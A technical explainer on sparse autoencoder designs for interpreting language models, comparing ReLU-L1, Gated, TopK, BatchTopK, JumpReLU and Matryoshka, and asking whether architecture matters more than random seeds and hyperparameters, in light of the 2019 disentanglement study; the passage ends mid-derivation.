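# Does sparse autoencoder architecture matter more than random seeds and hyperparameters?

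## Sparse autoencoders and the 2019 study behind the question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The larger network, called the base model, is usually a language model. SAEs are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. There are at least six competing designs: ReLU-L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes progress among these designs as coming from small comparisons of test scores, with later work building on whichever variant won.

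In 2019, a group from Google, ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems trained more than 12,000 models designed to recover the separate factors behind a set of images. Papers in this older field proposed competing training objectives, but the choice of objective often affected the scores less than the random seed and tuning did. Researchers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in much the same way, and the question here is whether seeds and tuning also matter more than architecture for SAEs.

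### From activation vector to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that SAE researchers still use often, the vector has 768 entries. A single entry tends to respond in contexts with nothing obvious in common, rather than to one thing such as French or legal citations. Researchers call this polysemanticity. SAEs are based on the hope that meanings correspond to directions, which are particular weighted combinations of all the entries, and that only a few of these directions are active on any one token.

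The SAE has two halves. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write them as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the activation vector, the two W's are matrices of weights and the two b's are offsets. The first line is the encoder. It compares h with a long list of directions, one for each unit of the SAE, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. What remains is z, a long list with few non-zero entries. Each position in z is a latent, and its value is the strength with which that latent fires. The second line is the decoder, which has one direction for each latent and adds up the directions of the active ones in proportion to their strengths. If only latents 17 and 902 fire on some token, at strengths 2.0 and 0.5, then ĥ is 2.0 times the decoder direction of latent 17, plus 0.5 times that of latent 902, plus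 the offset. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary. The number of latents is its width.

Training adjusts the weights so as to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its copy. The second is a penalty on active latents, weighted by α. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, since an SAE with more active latents can copy the vector more accurately. Some designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents directly.

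Neither term in the training objective measures meaning. Training favors a latent that fires exactly on legal citations only if it also helps reconstruct the vectors efficiently. Researchers have to judge afterwards whether a latent captures a feature, meaning a real property of the base model. They have no list of the true features to check against, so they use proxies. The simplest is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. SAEBench, the standard test suite, adds several others, such as how well a handful of latents can classify texts by language or by the profession of the person described.

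"Architecture" here means σ together with the training loss, because the competing designs differ in one or both. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the width, the learning rate, the number of training tokens and the target sparsity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, on GPT-2, the width was 16,384 and L0 was 64. The line between architecture and hyperparameters is a convention. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) count architectural details among the hyperparameters in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a study of noise across machine learning.

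A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it fixes the random choices of a run, above all the initial weights. The seed matters because the SAE loss has many local optima, points where no small adjustment lowers the loss, and the one a run reaches depends on its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the initial weights and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also used the seed to select the text samples for training and evaluation. Two studies of "seed variation" can therefore cover different amounts of randomness.

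Random seeds also affect the scoring of trained SAEs. Many tests use an evaluation seed to choose random samples of latents or texts, so the same SAE can get a different score under a different seed. Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with different evaluation seeds, so any spread in the scores had to come from the test.

### When two dictionaries hold the same direction

It is easy to compare the scores of two training runs that differ only in their seed, but harder to compare what they learned, because latents come in no particular order. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an SAE's latents, moving encoder rows and decoder columns together, makes the weights look entirely different but leaves the function exactly the same, so latent 17 in one SAE has no special tie to latent 17 in another.

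Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, with the same seed. An earlier study had aligned Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

Studies compare two latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Most studies count two latents as a match at 0.7 or more, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This threshold is strict in 768 dimensions, though it would be lenient in two. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a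 cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, and even the closest match to a given direction among 16,384 random ones has a similarity of only about 0.14.

Given all the pairwise similarities, there are two common ways to pair the latents up. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, so each latent gets one partner and no partner serves twice. Nearest-neighbour matching takes, for each latent in one SAE, the most similar latent in the other, and lets several latents share it. A small case shows how they can disagree. Let SAE 1 have latents a and b, and SAE 2 latents c and d, with these similarities:

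| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a and b with c, and both similarities exceed 0.7, so every feature in SAE 1 has a counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a with c and b with d, because their similarities total 1.1, against 0.9 for pairing a with d and b with c. Only a then has a counterpart above 0.7, which is half of SAE 1. The choice of method would matter a great deal if SAEs often had several near-copies of one direction.

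The choice between the Hungarian method and nearest-neighbour matching matters little in practice. Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian method on principle but found essentially the same fraction of shared latents with both. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours because it requires much less computation. When they compared the two methods, the intersection of the two sets of matched latents was 97.8% of their union.

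The definition of "shared" makes more of a difference, and a percentage of shared or stable latents means little without it. Paulo and Belrose use a strict definition, in which the encoder and decoder directions must both pick out the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that criterion alongside an easier one, the fraction of latents whose best decoder match exceeds 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, but across many more runs. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in seed, and for each latent of one SAE they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same cosine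 rule, but its main experiments have only three seeds, so a "stable" latent is one with a match in both of the other SAEs.

Latents can also be compared by which inputs they fire on, or by how removing them affects the base model's output. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) made the first comparison on CLIP, a model that links images and text. It recorded each latent's average activation on 50,000 images and paired latents with similar records. This ranked the competing methods in the same order of consistency as decoder matching did. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) treats the effect of removal as a separate test, and recommends that studies report how many matched pairs pass it alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. In its experiments on DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed grew from layer 6 to layer 11, so a high cosine does not guarantee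 that two latents are interchangeable.

### Twelve thousand models and no clear winner

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) prompted the question. It studied representations of images, in a field that assumes each image is generated by a few independent factors, such as the lighting and an object's shape, colour and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate.

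The standard tool for this was the variational autoencoder (VAE). Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder and trains on reconstruction plus a second term, but it is narrower. The VAEs in this study encoded each image as ten numbers. The second term in the loss pushes those numbers towards a simple random distribution with independent coordinates, and all six methods in the comparison strengthen or modify that push. β-VAE multiplies the term by a factor β. AnnealedVAE lets more information through the bottleneck as training goes on. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on statistical dependence between the coordinates, while DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between them in slightly different ways. The analogy with SAEs is fairly close. In both fields, competing designs alter the loss to try to produce more meaningful units, one setting controls the strength of the extra term,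 and training uses no labels.

The paper opens with a proof that this hope cannot succeed in general. Take any set of two or more independent factors. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many ways exist to remix them so that every new coordinate depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays exactly as it was. The familiar case is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points: turn it by 45 degrees and it looks the same, though each new axis now blends both old ones. Since the original factors and the remixed ones can produce identical images, a method that sees only images has no way to tell which set to recover. Success has to come from some built-in preference in the method that happens to suit the data. The authors are careful to add that real data may well have structure that such a preference can exploit, and this is why they went on to run experiments. (An SAE's demand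 for sparsity is a preference of this kind.)

The study trained each of the six methods at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. β-VAE, for instance, ran with β at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16, and FactorVAE with its penalty weight between 10 and 100. Everything else was the same for all methods, including the network, optimiser, batch size, ten coordinates and 300,000 training steps. The data sets were small and mostly synthetic, so the true factors were known. Four were variants of dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, three of them with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* added. The others showed cars, toys and coloured 3D objects. The study then scored every model against the true factors with six metrics, which differ in detail. One, for example, measures how much more information the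 best coordinate gives about a factor than the second best does.

The six methods' score ranges overlapped heavily. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets and metrics, but none was consistently ahead. Seeds mattered a great deal, even within a single method. Plots of the 50 seeds at each regularisation strength showed many cases in which a lucky seed at a poor strength outscored an unlucky seed at a good one.

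Anyone using these methods needs a way to find the good runs. This is easy if the true factors are known, but then there is little point in learning without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear pattern linking disentanglement to quantities that can be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error. They also tested whether good settings carry over to new runs. They picked the method and strength that scored best for one seed, on one metric and one data set, retrained with another seed, and checked whether the result scored at least as well as a model picked at random. Chance alone would give a success rate of about 50%, or a little more because ties count as wins.

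| Where the setting was put to use | Success rate, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Same metric, same data set | 80.7% |
| Different metric, same data set | 62.6% |
| Same metric, different data set | 59.3% |
| Different metric, different data set | 54.9% |

In the top row, the experimenter already knows which setting won on the same data set and metric, but with a different seed that setting still loses to a random pick about one time in five. When the setting is transferred to a different data set, its advantage over a random pick nearly disappears.

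Two follow-ups by the same group appeared in 2020. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models, adding an eighth data set (images of a real robotic arm) and a seventh metric. The success rates barely changed, at 81.9% in the easiest case, 59.6% across data sets and 52.7% across both data sets and metrics. In the same paper, two models that look about equally disentangled scored 0.66 and 0.33 on one metric but 0.77 and 0.94 on another, so the two metrics rank them in opposite order. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) concludes that it is not clear which method practitioners should use, and that choosing good settings and good runs seems to matter more.

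### What a variance share measures

The most quoted result from the 2019 study is that the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores, on average over data sets and metrics. The same kind of number will come up again for SAEs, so working one out by hand is useful.

If objective A scores 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 over three runs and objective B scores 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, their averages are 0.70 and 0.75, and the average of all six runs is 0.725. The spread between objectives is the squared distance of each objective's average from the overall average, counted once per run, which gives 6 × 0.025² = 0.00375. The spread within objectives is the sum of the squared distances of each run from its own objective's average. Four runs lie 0.10 away and two lie on the average, which gives 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. The variance share of the objective is therefore 0.00375 / (0.00375 + 0.04), or about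 9%.

If the averages stay the same but the spread shrinks, so that A scores 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71 and B scores 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76, the objective's part is still 0.00375. The part within the groups falls to 4 × 0.01² = 0.0004, so the objective's share rises to about 90%.

Objective B beats objective A by 0.05 in both cases, but the choice of objective explains almost none of the variance in one case and almost all of it in the other. A variance share measures the gap between objectives relative to whatever else varied in the experiment. It does not measure how large the gap is or whether it matters.

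Small samples can also inflate these shares by chance. With two groups of three runs and no real difference between them, chance alone produces a share of 20% on average, so the 9% above would not be evidence of a real difference. Chanin simulated pure noise for a typical SAE experiment, with four variants, three training seeds each and nine checkpoints per run. The share of the variance attributed to the variant exceeded 5% about one time in five and 10% about one time in fifty, and chance became a really poor explanation only above 20%. The 2019 study avoids this problem because it had 1,800 models per data set, so chance would contribute well under 1% to the objective's share.

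Locatello and colleagues also divided the other 63%. When they based the prediction on the combination of objective and regularisation strength, the explained share rose from 37% to 59%, and they attributed the remaining 41% to the seed. Regularisation strength therefore adds 22 percentage points, less than the objective's 37. The paper's summary, that seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the choice of model, holds on average for the two taken together but not for the hyperparameter alone.

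The averages also hide a great deal. The objective's share ran from 1%, for one metric on the cars, to 89%, for the same metric on the *Scream* images. Averaging the authors' published shares over the six metrics gives the following picture for each data set, in per cent (rounding takes some rows to 101):

| Data set | Objective | Added by strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19 | 13 | 68 |
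| Shapes3D | 20 | 36 | 44 |
| Cars3D | 25 | 16 | 60 |
| Color-dSprites | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| dSprites | 34 | 26 | 41 |
| Scream-dSprites | 63 | 14 | 24 |
| SmallNORB | 65 | 18 | 17 |

On two of the seven data sets, *Scream*-dSprites and SmallNORB, the objective matters more than strength and seed combined. On *Scream*-dSprites, this may be partly because AnnealedVAE did poorly, since a single failing method drives the group averages apart and inflates the objective's share for all methods. Tests on these two data sets alone would have led to the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

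The column for regularisation strength deserves the most suspicion because its size depends on which strengths the experimenters tried, as they acknowledge. They fixed six values per method in advance and added none after seeing results, to avoid biasing the study, and they note that particular methods might have done better with a different set. The values of β ran from 1, which is a plain VAE, to 16. A range of 4 to 8 would probably have attributed less of the variance to the strength and more to the objective. The study never varied the learning rate, the batch size or the number of coordinates. If it had, the objective's 37% would very likely have been smaller. Bouthillier and colleagues make the general point that the range of a parameter search is an arbitrary choice. In experiments on five ordinary supervised tasks, they repeated the whole tuning procedure many times, in one variant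 with slightly shifted grids. This alone changed the results about as much as new initial weights did.

The comparison of objective with seed (37% against 41%) is more reliable than the comparison of objective with hyperparameters, because nobody chooses a range for seeds. Fifty seeds are a sample of the variation that the training procedure produces anyway. Researchers still have to decide whether the seed controls only the initial weights or also the data.

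Whether SAE architecture matters more than hyperparameters therefore depends on which hyperparameters are varied and how far. An experiment that sweeps L0 from 20 to 640 and one that holds it near 50 can give opposite but correct answers about the same six architectures.

### Agreement between seeds as a sign of quality

The 2019 result left practitioners with no way to pick a good run without labels. Within months, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They hypothesized that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from each other. If so, a model that resembles those trained from other seeds is probably a good one. Their method trains several seeds at each setting, compares the models in pairs, and gives a high score when each informative coordinate of one model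 corresponds strongly to a single coordinate of the other, regardless of order or sign. On 5,400 models from six classes of VAE, this ranking did about as well as rankings that used the true factors.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies the score of Duan and colleagues to language models, using it to choose the sparsity level and learning rate of autoencoders trained on their activations. This use calls for some caution, because Duan and colleagues justify their hypothesis with theory specific to VAEs and warn that it may fail for other kinds of model. Many VAE researchers still choose models by simpler means. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained each model under ten seeds, found markedly different encodings, and reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction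 error for each family of models, acknowledging that this is a best case. Locatello and colleagues had found reconstruction error, among other quantities, to be a poor guide.

For VAEs, a score closely reflected what a representation contained, because the metrics compared ten coordinates with a known list of factors. SAEs trained on language models have no such list to compare against, and their dictionaries have thousands of directions. A score averaged over so many latents could stay almost constant from seed to seed while many individual latents change, since two different sets of directions may reconstruct the same vectors equally well. Two architectures could also score differently and still share most of their latents. The 2019 question therefore becomes two questions for SAEs: how much architecture changes a dictionary's score, compared with seed and hyperparameters, and how much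 it changes which features the dictionary contains.

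## How the six architectures differ

All six designs share the decoder and the first step of the encoder, u = W_enc h + b_enc, which gives each latent one number, its pre-activation. They differ in how they compute z from u and in the training loss. Most were developed to fix a problem in an earlier design.

### ReLU-L1, Gated and the problem of shrinkage

The oldest of the six uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone:

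z = ReLU(u)

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The penalty ‖z‖₁, called the L1 norm, is the sum of the latents' strengths. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. The sum of strengths does have a slope, but it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires.

The result is shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of every strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a single latent whose correct strength is 1. With α = 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1/2, so training gives the latent half its correct strength. More generally, the strength that minimizes this loss is the correct one minus α/2. The effect can be large in real SAEs. On attention outputs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an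 open Google model, the reconstructions from the paper's ReLU-L1 SAE with an L0 of about 11 would have fit best if multiplied by 1.4. At an L0 of about 330, the best factor was 1.12.

A ReLU-L1 SAE also doesn't let the experimenter set L0 directly. The experimenter picks α, trains the SAE, and measures the resulting L0. Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the SAE sparser, because halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the L1 term but leaves ĥ unchanged. Training code prevents this by holding the decoder directions at length 1 or by weighting each strength by the length of its direction.

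The Gated SAE was the response of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues to shrinkage. It gives the encoder two sets of pre-activations, one to decide whether a latent fires and one to decide how strongly:

z = 1[u_gate > 0] · ReLU(u_mag)

The first factor is 1 where the gate is open and 0 elsewhere. To save parameters, the two halves share their encoder directions, and each latent has only its own scale and offsets. The loss has three terms:

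L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖ReLU(u_gate)‖₁ + ‖h − ĥ_frozen(ReLU(u_gate))‖²

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the strengths that the decoder uses. But an on/off gate has no slope either, so the first term cannot train it. The third term trains the gate by passing its positive pre-activations through a frozen copy of the decoder and penalizing the reconstruction error. The copy is frozen so that these shrunken values do not affect the real decoder's training, and unfreezing it reduced performance. The second pass through the decoder adds about 50% to the computation in each training step. L0 still depends on α, which has to be set by trial and error.

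Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that curing shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement in reconstruction. They took a trained ReLU-L1 SAE, froze all its directions, and learned just a new scale and offset for each latent. Shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. They conclude that Gated training finds better encoder and decoder directions. The decoder's share of that improvement looks modest in an appendix to the same paper, where a search algorithm replaced both encoders and chose the active latents. The best ReLU-L1 dictionary, from a run with an L0 near 100, then did nearly as well as the best Gated one. So a good part of the Gated SAE's advantage probably lies in the encoder, and both the design and the L0 used in training affected the quality of the dictionary.

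### TopK, BatchTopK and dead latents

A team at OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. The TopK SAE of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(u)

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) · L_aux

In a TopK SAE, L0 equals k, which is chosen in advance. Removing the L1 term should also remove shrinkage. This was tested by keeping the set of active latents fixed while an optimiser adjusted their strengths to improve the reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them down, but showed no consistent upward shift in TopK SAEs.

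The extra term L_aux addresses dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens. A latent that never fires gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay dead. This is a problem for very wide SAEs of any design. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and in their own tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. A dictionary can therefore use far fewer directions than its nominal width suggests.

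Gao and colleagues found two remedies for dead latents. One is to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The other is an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which trains the dead latents closest to activating (typically 512 of them) to reconstruct the part of h that the SAE missed. AuxK adds their error to the training loss with a weight of 1/32 and increases training compute by about 10%. With both remedies, 7% of the latents were dead in the team's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. AuxK adds three settings: the number of dead latents to use, the weight of the loss, and the number of tokens for which a latent must stay inactive to count as dead. Gao and colleagues report that training is not very sensitive to the first two.

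TopK gives every token exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term, a limitation noted in the TopK paper. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint. In a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across the whole batch, so tokens use k latents on average but each can use more or fewer. The loss is the same as for TopK, including AuxK. In one trained SAE, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that opens each text, which carries little information, was among the tokens that used very few.

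Pooling makes the activations a token keeps depend on the other tokens in its batch. This is tolerable in training but awkward afterwards, when someone wants to run the SAE on one sentence. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They average the smallest surviving activation from each of many batches and zero everything below that average. Recent work does the same. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK with a fixed threshold after training for all its SAEs.

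### JumpReLU and its learned thresholds

JumpReLU SAEs have thresholds from the start, one for each latent, and training adjusts them. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define the design by

z_i = u_i if u_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents, the quantity that L1 only approximates.

A toy case from the earlier Gated paper shows why a threshold helps. Suppose a latent's pre-activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when its feature is present, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when its feature is absent, because other features interfere. A plain ReLU fires on half of the inputs without the feature. A threshold at 1 cuts this to about 16% and misses only about 2% of the inputs with the feature. A ReLU can match this by lowering its offset by 1, but that brings back shrinkage, because its output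 is then 1 too low whenever it detects the feature.

The hard part is training θ. Neither term of the loss changes when a threshold moves slightly, unless some pre-activation lies exactly on it, so the slope for any single input is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, however, because a few inputs are always close to the line. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues derive its slope as

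(E[I_i | u_i = θ_i] − α) · p_i(θ_i)

Here p_i is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, and I_i measures how much reconstruction would worsen if the latent stopped firing on a borderline input. The threshold therefore rises when borderline firings improve reconstruction by less than α, and falls when they improve it by more. The method estimates the slope from only the pre-activations inside a narrow window around θ. The width of this window, called the bandwidth, is the design's extra setting. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, and one that is too wide biases it. A bandwidth of 0.001 worked across the models and layers tested, with activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

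In this scheme the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. All the other weights train on reconstruction alone, as they do in TopK.

Unlike TopK, however, JumpReLU does not let researchers set L0 directly, and the α that gives a particular L0 on one model is a poor guide to the value needed on another. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda needed α values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B.

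### Two tokens under four rules

Suppose an SAE has four latents, and the first row below shows their pre-activations on two tokens. To make the errors easy to compute, assume that the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the positive pre-activations are the correct strengths. The last column shows the squared reconstruction error over both tokens.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Active latents | Error |
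|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.5 | | |
| ReLU, no penalty | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 7 | 0 |
| ReLU with L1, α = 1.4 | 2.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2.37 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.86 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.41 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.7 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.41 |

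ReLU without a penalty is hardly sparse. An L1 weight of 1.4 subtracts α/2 = 0.7 from every strength, which sets the three weakest latents to zero and shrinks the other four. TopK doesn't shrink the strengths it keeps, but it must keep two latents per token, so it drops a 0.9 on token A and keeps a 0.6 on token B. BatchTopK ranks all eight strengths together, so it keeps the 0.9 and drops the 0.6. JumpReLU gives the same result with any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8.

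The example keeps the pre-activations fixed, but they change during training. An encoder trained with TopK can adapt to the rule, for instance by raising useful latents into the top two, so the differences between real SAEs may not match those in this table.

### Feature absorption and the Matryoshka loss

All the repairs so far concern how well an SAE rebuilds h from a given number of latents. Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption, a defect that reconstruction cannot reveal, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs that looks like a detector for tokens beginning with S. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent that responds to variants of that word fires instead. Removing this second latent had by far the largest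 effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", and the effect disappeared when the researchers first subtracted the "starts with S" direction from the latent.

Absorption happens when one concept implies another. For example, "short" implies "starts with S", so "short" is the child and "starts with S" is the parent. Suppose the parent has direction p and the child has direction c, at right angles to p. A dictionary without absorption has one latent for p and one for c, and both fire on "short". In a dictionary with absorption, the child's latent has the decoder direction c + p, and the parent's latent has an encoder that subtracts c, so it doesn't fire on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the one with absorption uses only one active latent for "short" instead of two.

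Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty rewards every step in this direction. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, then the parent's latent fires at strength 1 − δ on inputs that contain both concepts, and the expected L1 term is

P(both) · (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

Reconstruction stays perfect as δ rises, so the loss falls steadily. In the main toy model, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The L1 term is therefore 0.30 for a dictionary without absorption and 0.25 for one with it. If the parent's strength varies, or the child sometimes appears alone, absorption is only partial.

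Dropping the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption. Under TopK or BatchTopK, using one fewer latent on "short" lets the SAE use another to reduce error elsewhere, so training still favors absorption. It occurred in a toy BatchTopK SAE with no L1 term and in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption shows that two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well but contain different latents.

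The remedy of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, is a change to the loss. It puts the latents in a fixed order and asks for a good reconstruction from the first few alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on, like nested dolls:

L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖² + (weight) · L_aux

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. For Gemma 2 2B the authors used five prefixes, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The activation rule is plain BatchTopK, applied once to the whole list.

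For token A in the table, BatchTopK kept 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9, with an error of 0.01. A Matryoshka loss with prefixes of two and four latents adds the error from using only the first two latents, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, for a total of 0.83. The third latent cannot reduce this added error, so training pushes the first two to reconstruct as much as they can by themselves.

The same pressure works against absorption if the parent's latent belongs to an early prefix and the child's does not. On "short", a parent latent with no absorption reconstructs p within the early prefix, leaving an error of 1 from the missing child. A fully absorbed parent latent does not fire, so the early prefix leaves an error of 2. For a degree of absorption δ between these extremes, the error is 1 + δ². Absorption also saves αδ in L1 penalty, so the best value of δ is α/2, compared with 1 under an ordinary loss. When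 α is small, almost no absorption remains.

This argument assumes that the parent latent enters in an earlier prefix than the child. Parents should often end up in earlier prefixes because they are useful on more inputs. In the toy model, a parent latent alone in the first prefix removes an error of 1 on 25% of inputs, while a child latent that has absorbed its parent removes an error of 2 on only 5%. But this order isn't guaranteed, and if a parent and child enter in the same prefix, nesting does not protect against absorption between them. The choice of prefix sizes is therefore a hyperparameter that matters. On Gemma, fixed sizes worked slightly better than sizes drawn at random for each batch. Training with five nested reconstructions took about 50% longer.

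For example, on a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". An SAE with 1,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily", and the latent corresponding to the original one no longer fired on that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent still fired on the name.

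The nested loss also rules out some reorderings of the latents, because only latents that enter at the same prefix can be swapped without changing the loss. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the hierarchy keeps early latents general without ensuring that the same useful latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

### How close the designs are

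Several of these rules are the same rule in different notation. In a Gated SAE with shared directions, the gate for one latent opens when w·h + b_gate > 0, and the strength is r(w·h) + b_mag, for some positive scale r. Multiplying the gate's condition by r and adding b_mag to both sides turns it into a condition on the strength itself:

r(w·h) + b_mag > b_mag − r·b_gate

This is a JumpReLU with the threshold θ = b_mag − r·b_gate. With r = 1, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −0.7, it is the JumpReLU from the worked example. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs therefore have the same encoder and differ only in how they are trained.

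TopK also fits the pattern. Gao and colleagues note that TopK without the encoder offset is a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by token so that exactly k latents pass. The offset made no difference to their final error. In the worked example, the threshold would lie between 0.9 and 1.2 for token A and between 0.2 and 0.6 for token B. BatchTopK uses one threshold per batch during training and a constant threshold afterward.

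| Design | Threshold on the pre-activations | Source of sparsity in training | How L0 is set | Main extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU-L1 | Zero | L1 penalty on strengths | Tuning α | Decoder length rule |
| Gated | Learned for each latent | L1 penalty on the gate | Tuning α | Revival of dead latents |
| TopK | Varies by token | Cap | Choosing k | AuxK |
| BatchTopK | Varies by batch, then fixed | Cap on the average | Choosing k | AuxK |
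| JumpReLU | Learned for each latent | L0 penalty | Tuning α | Bandwidth |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK | Cap on the average, with nested errors | Choosing k | AuxK, prefix sizes |

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, give a more general account. They start from sparse coding, the older problem of finding the best sparse z for a fixed dictionary. A standard method solves it in repeated steps, and each step applies a proximal operator. Given a list u and a penalty R, this operator returns the list v that minimises

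½‖v − u‖² + R(v)

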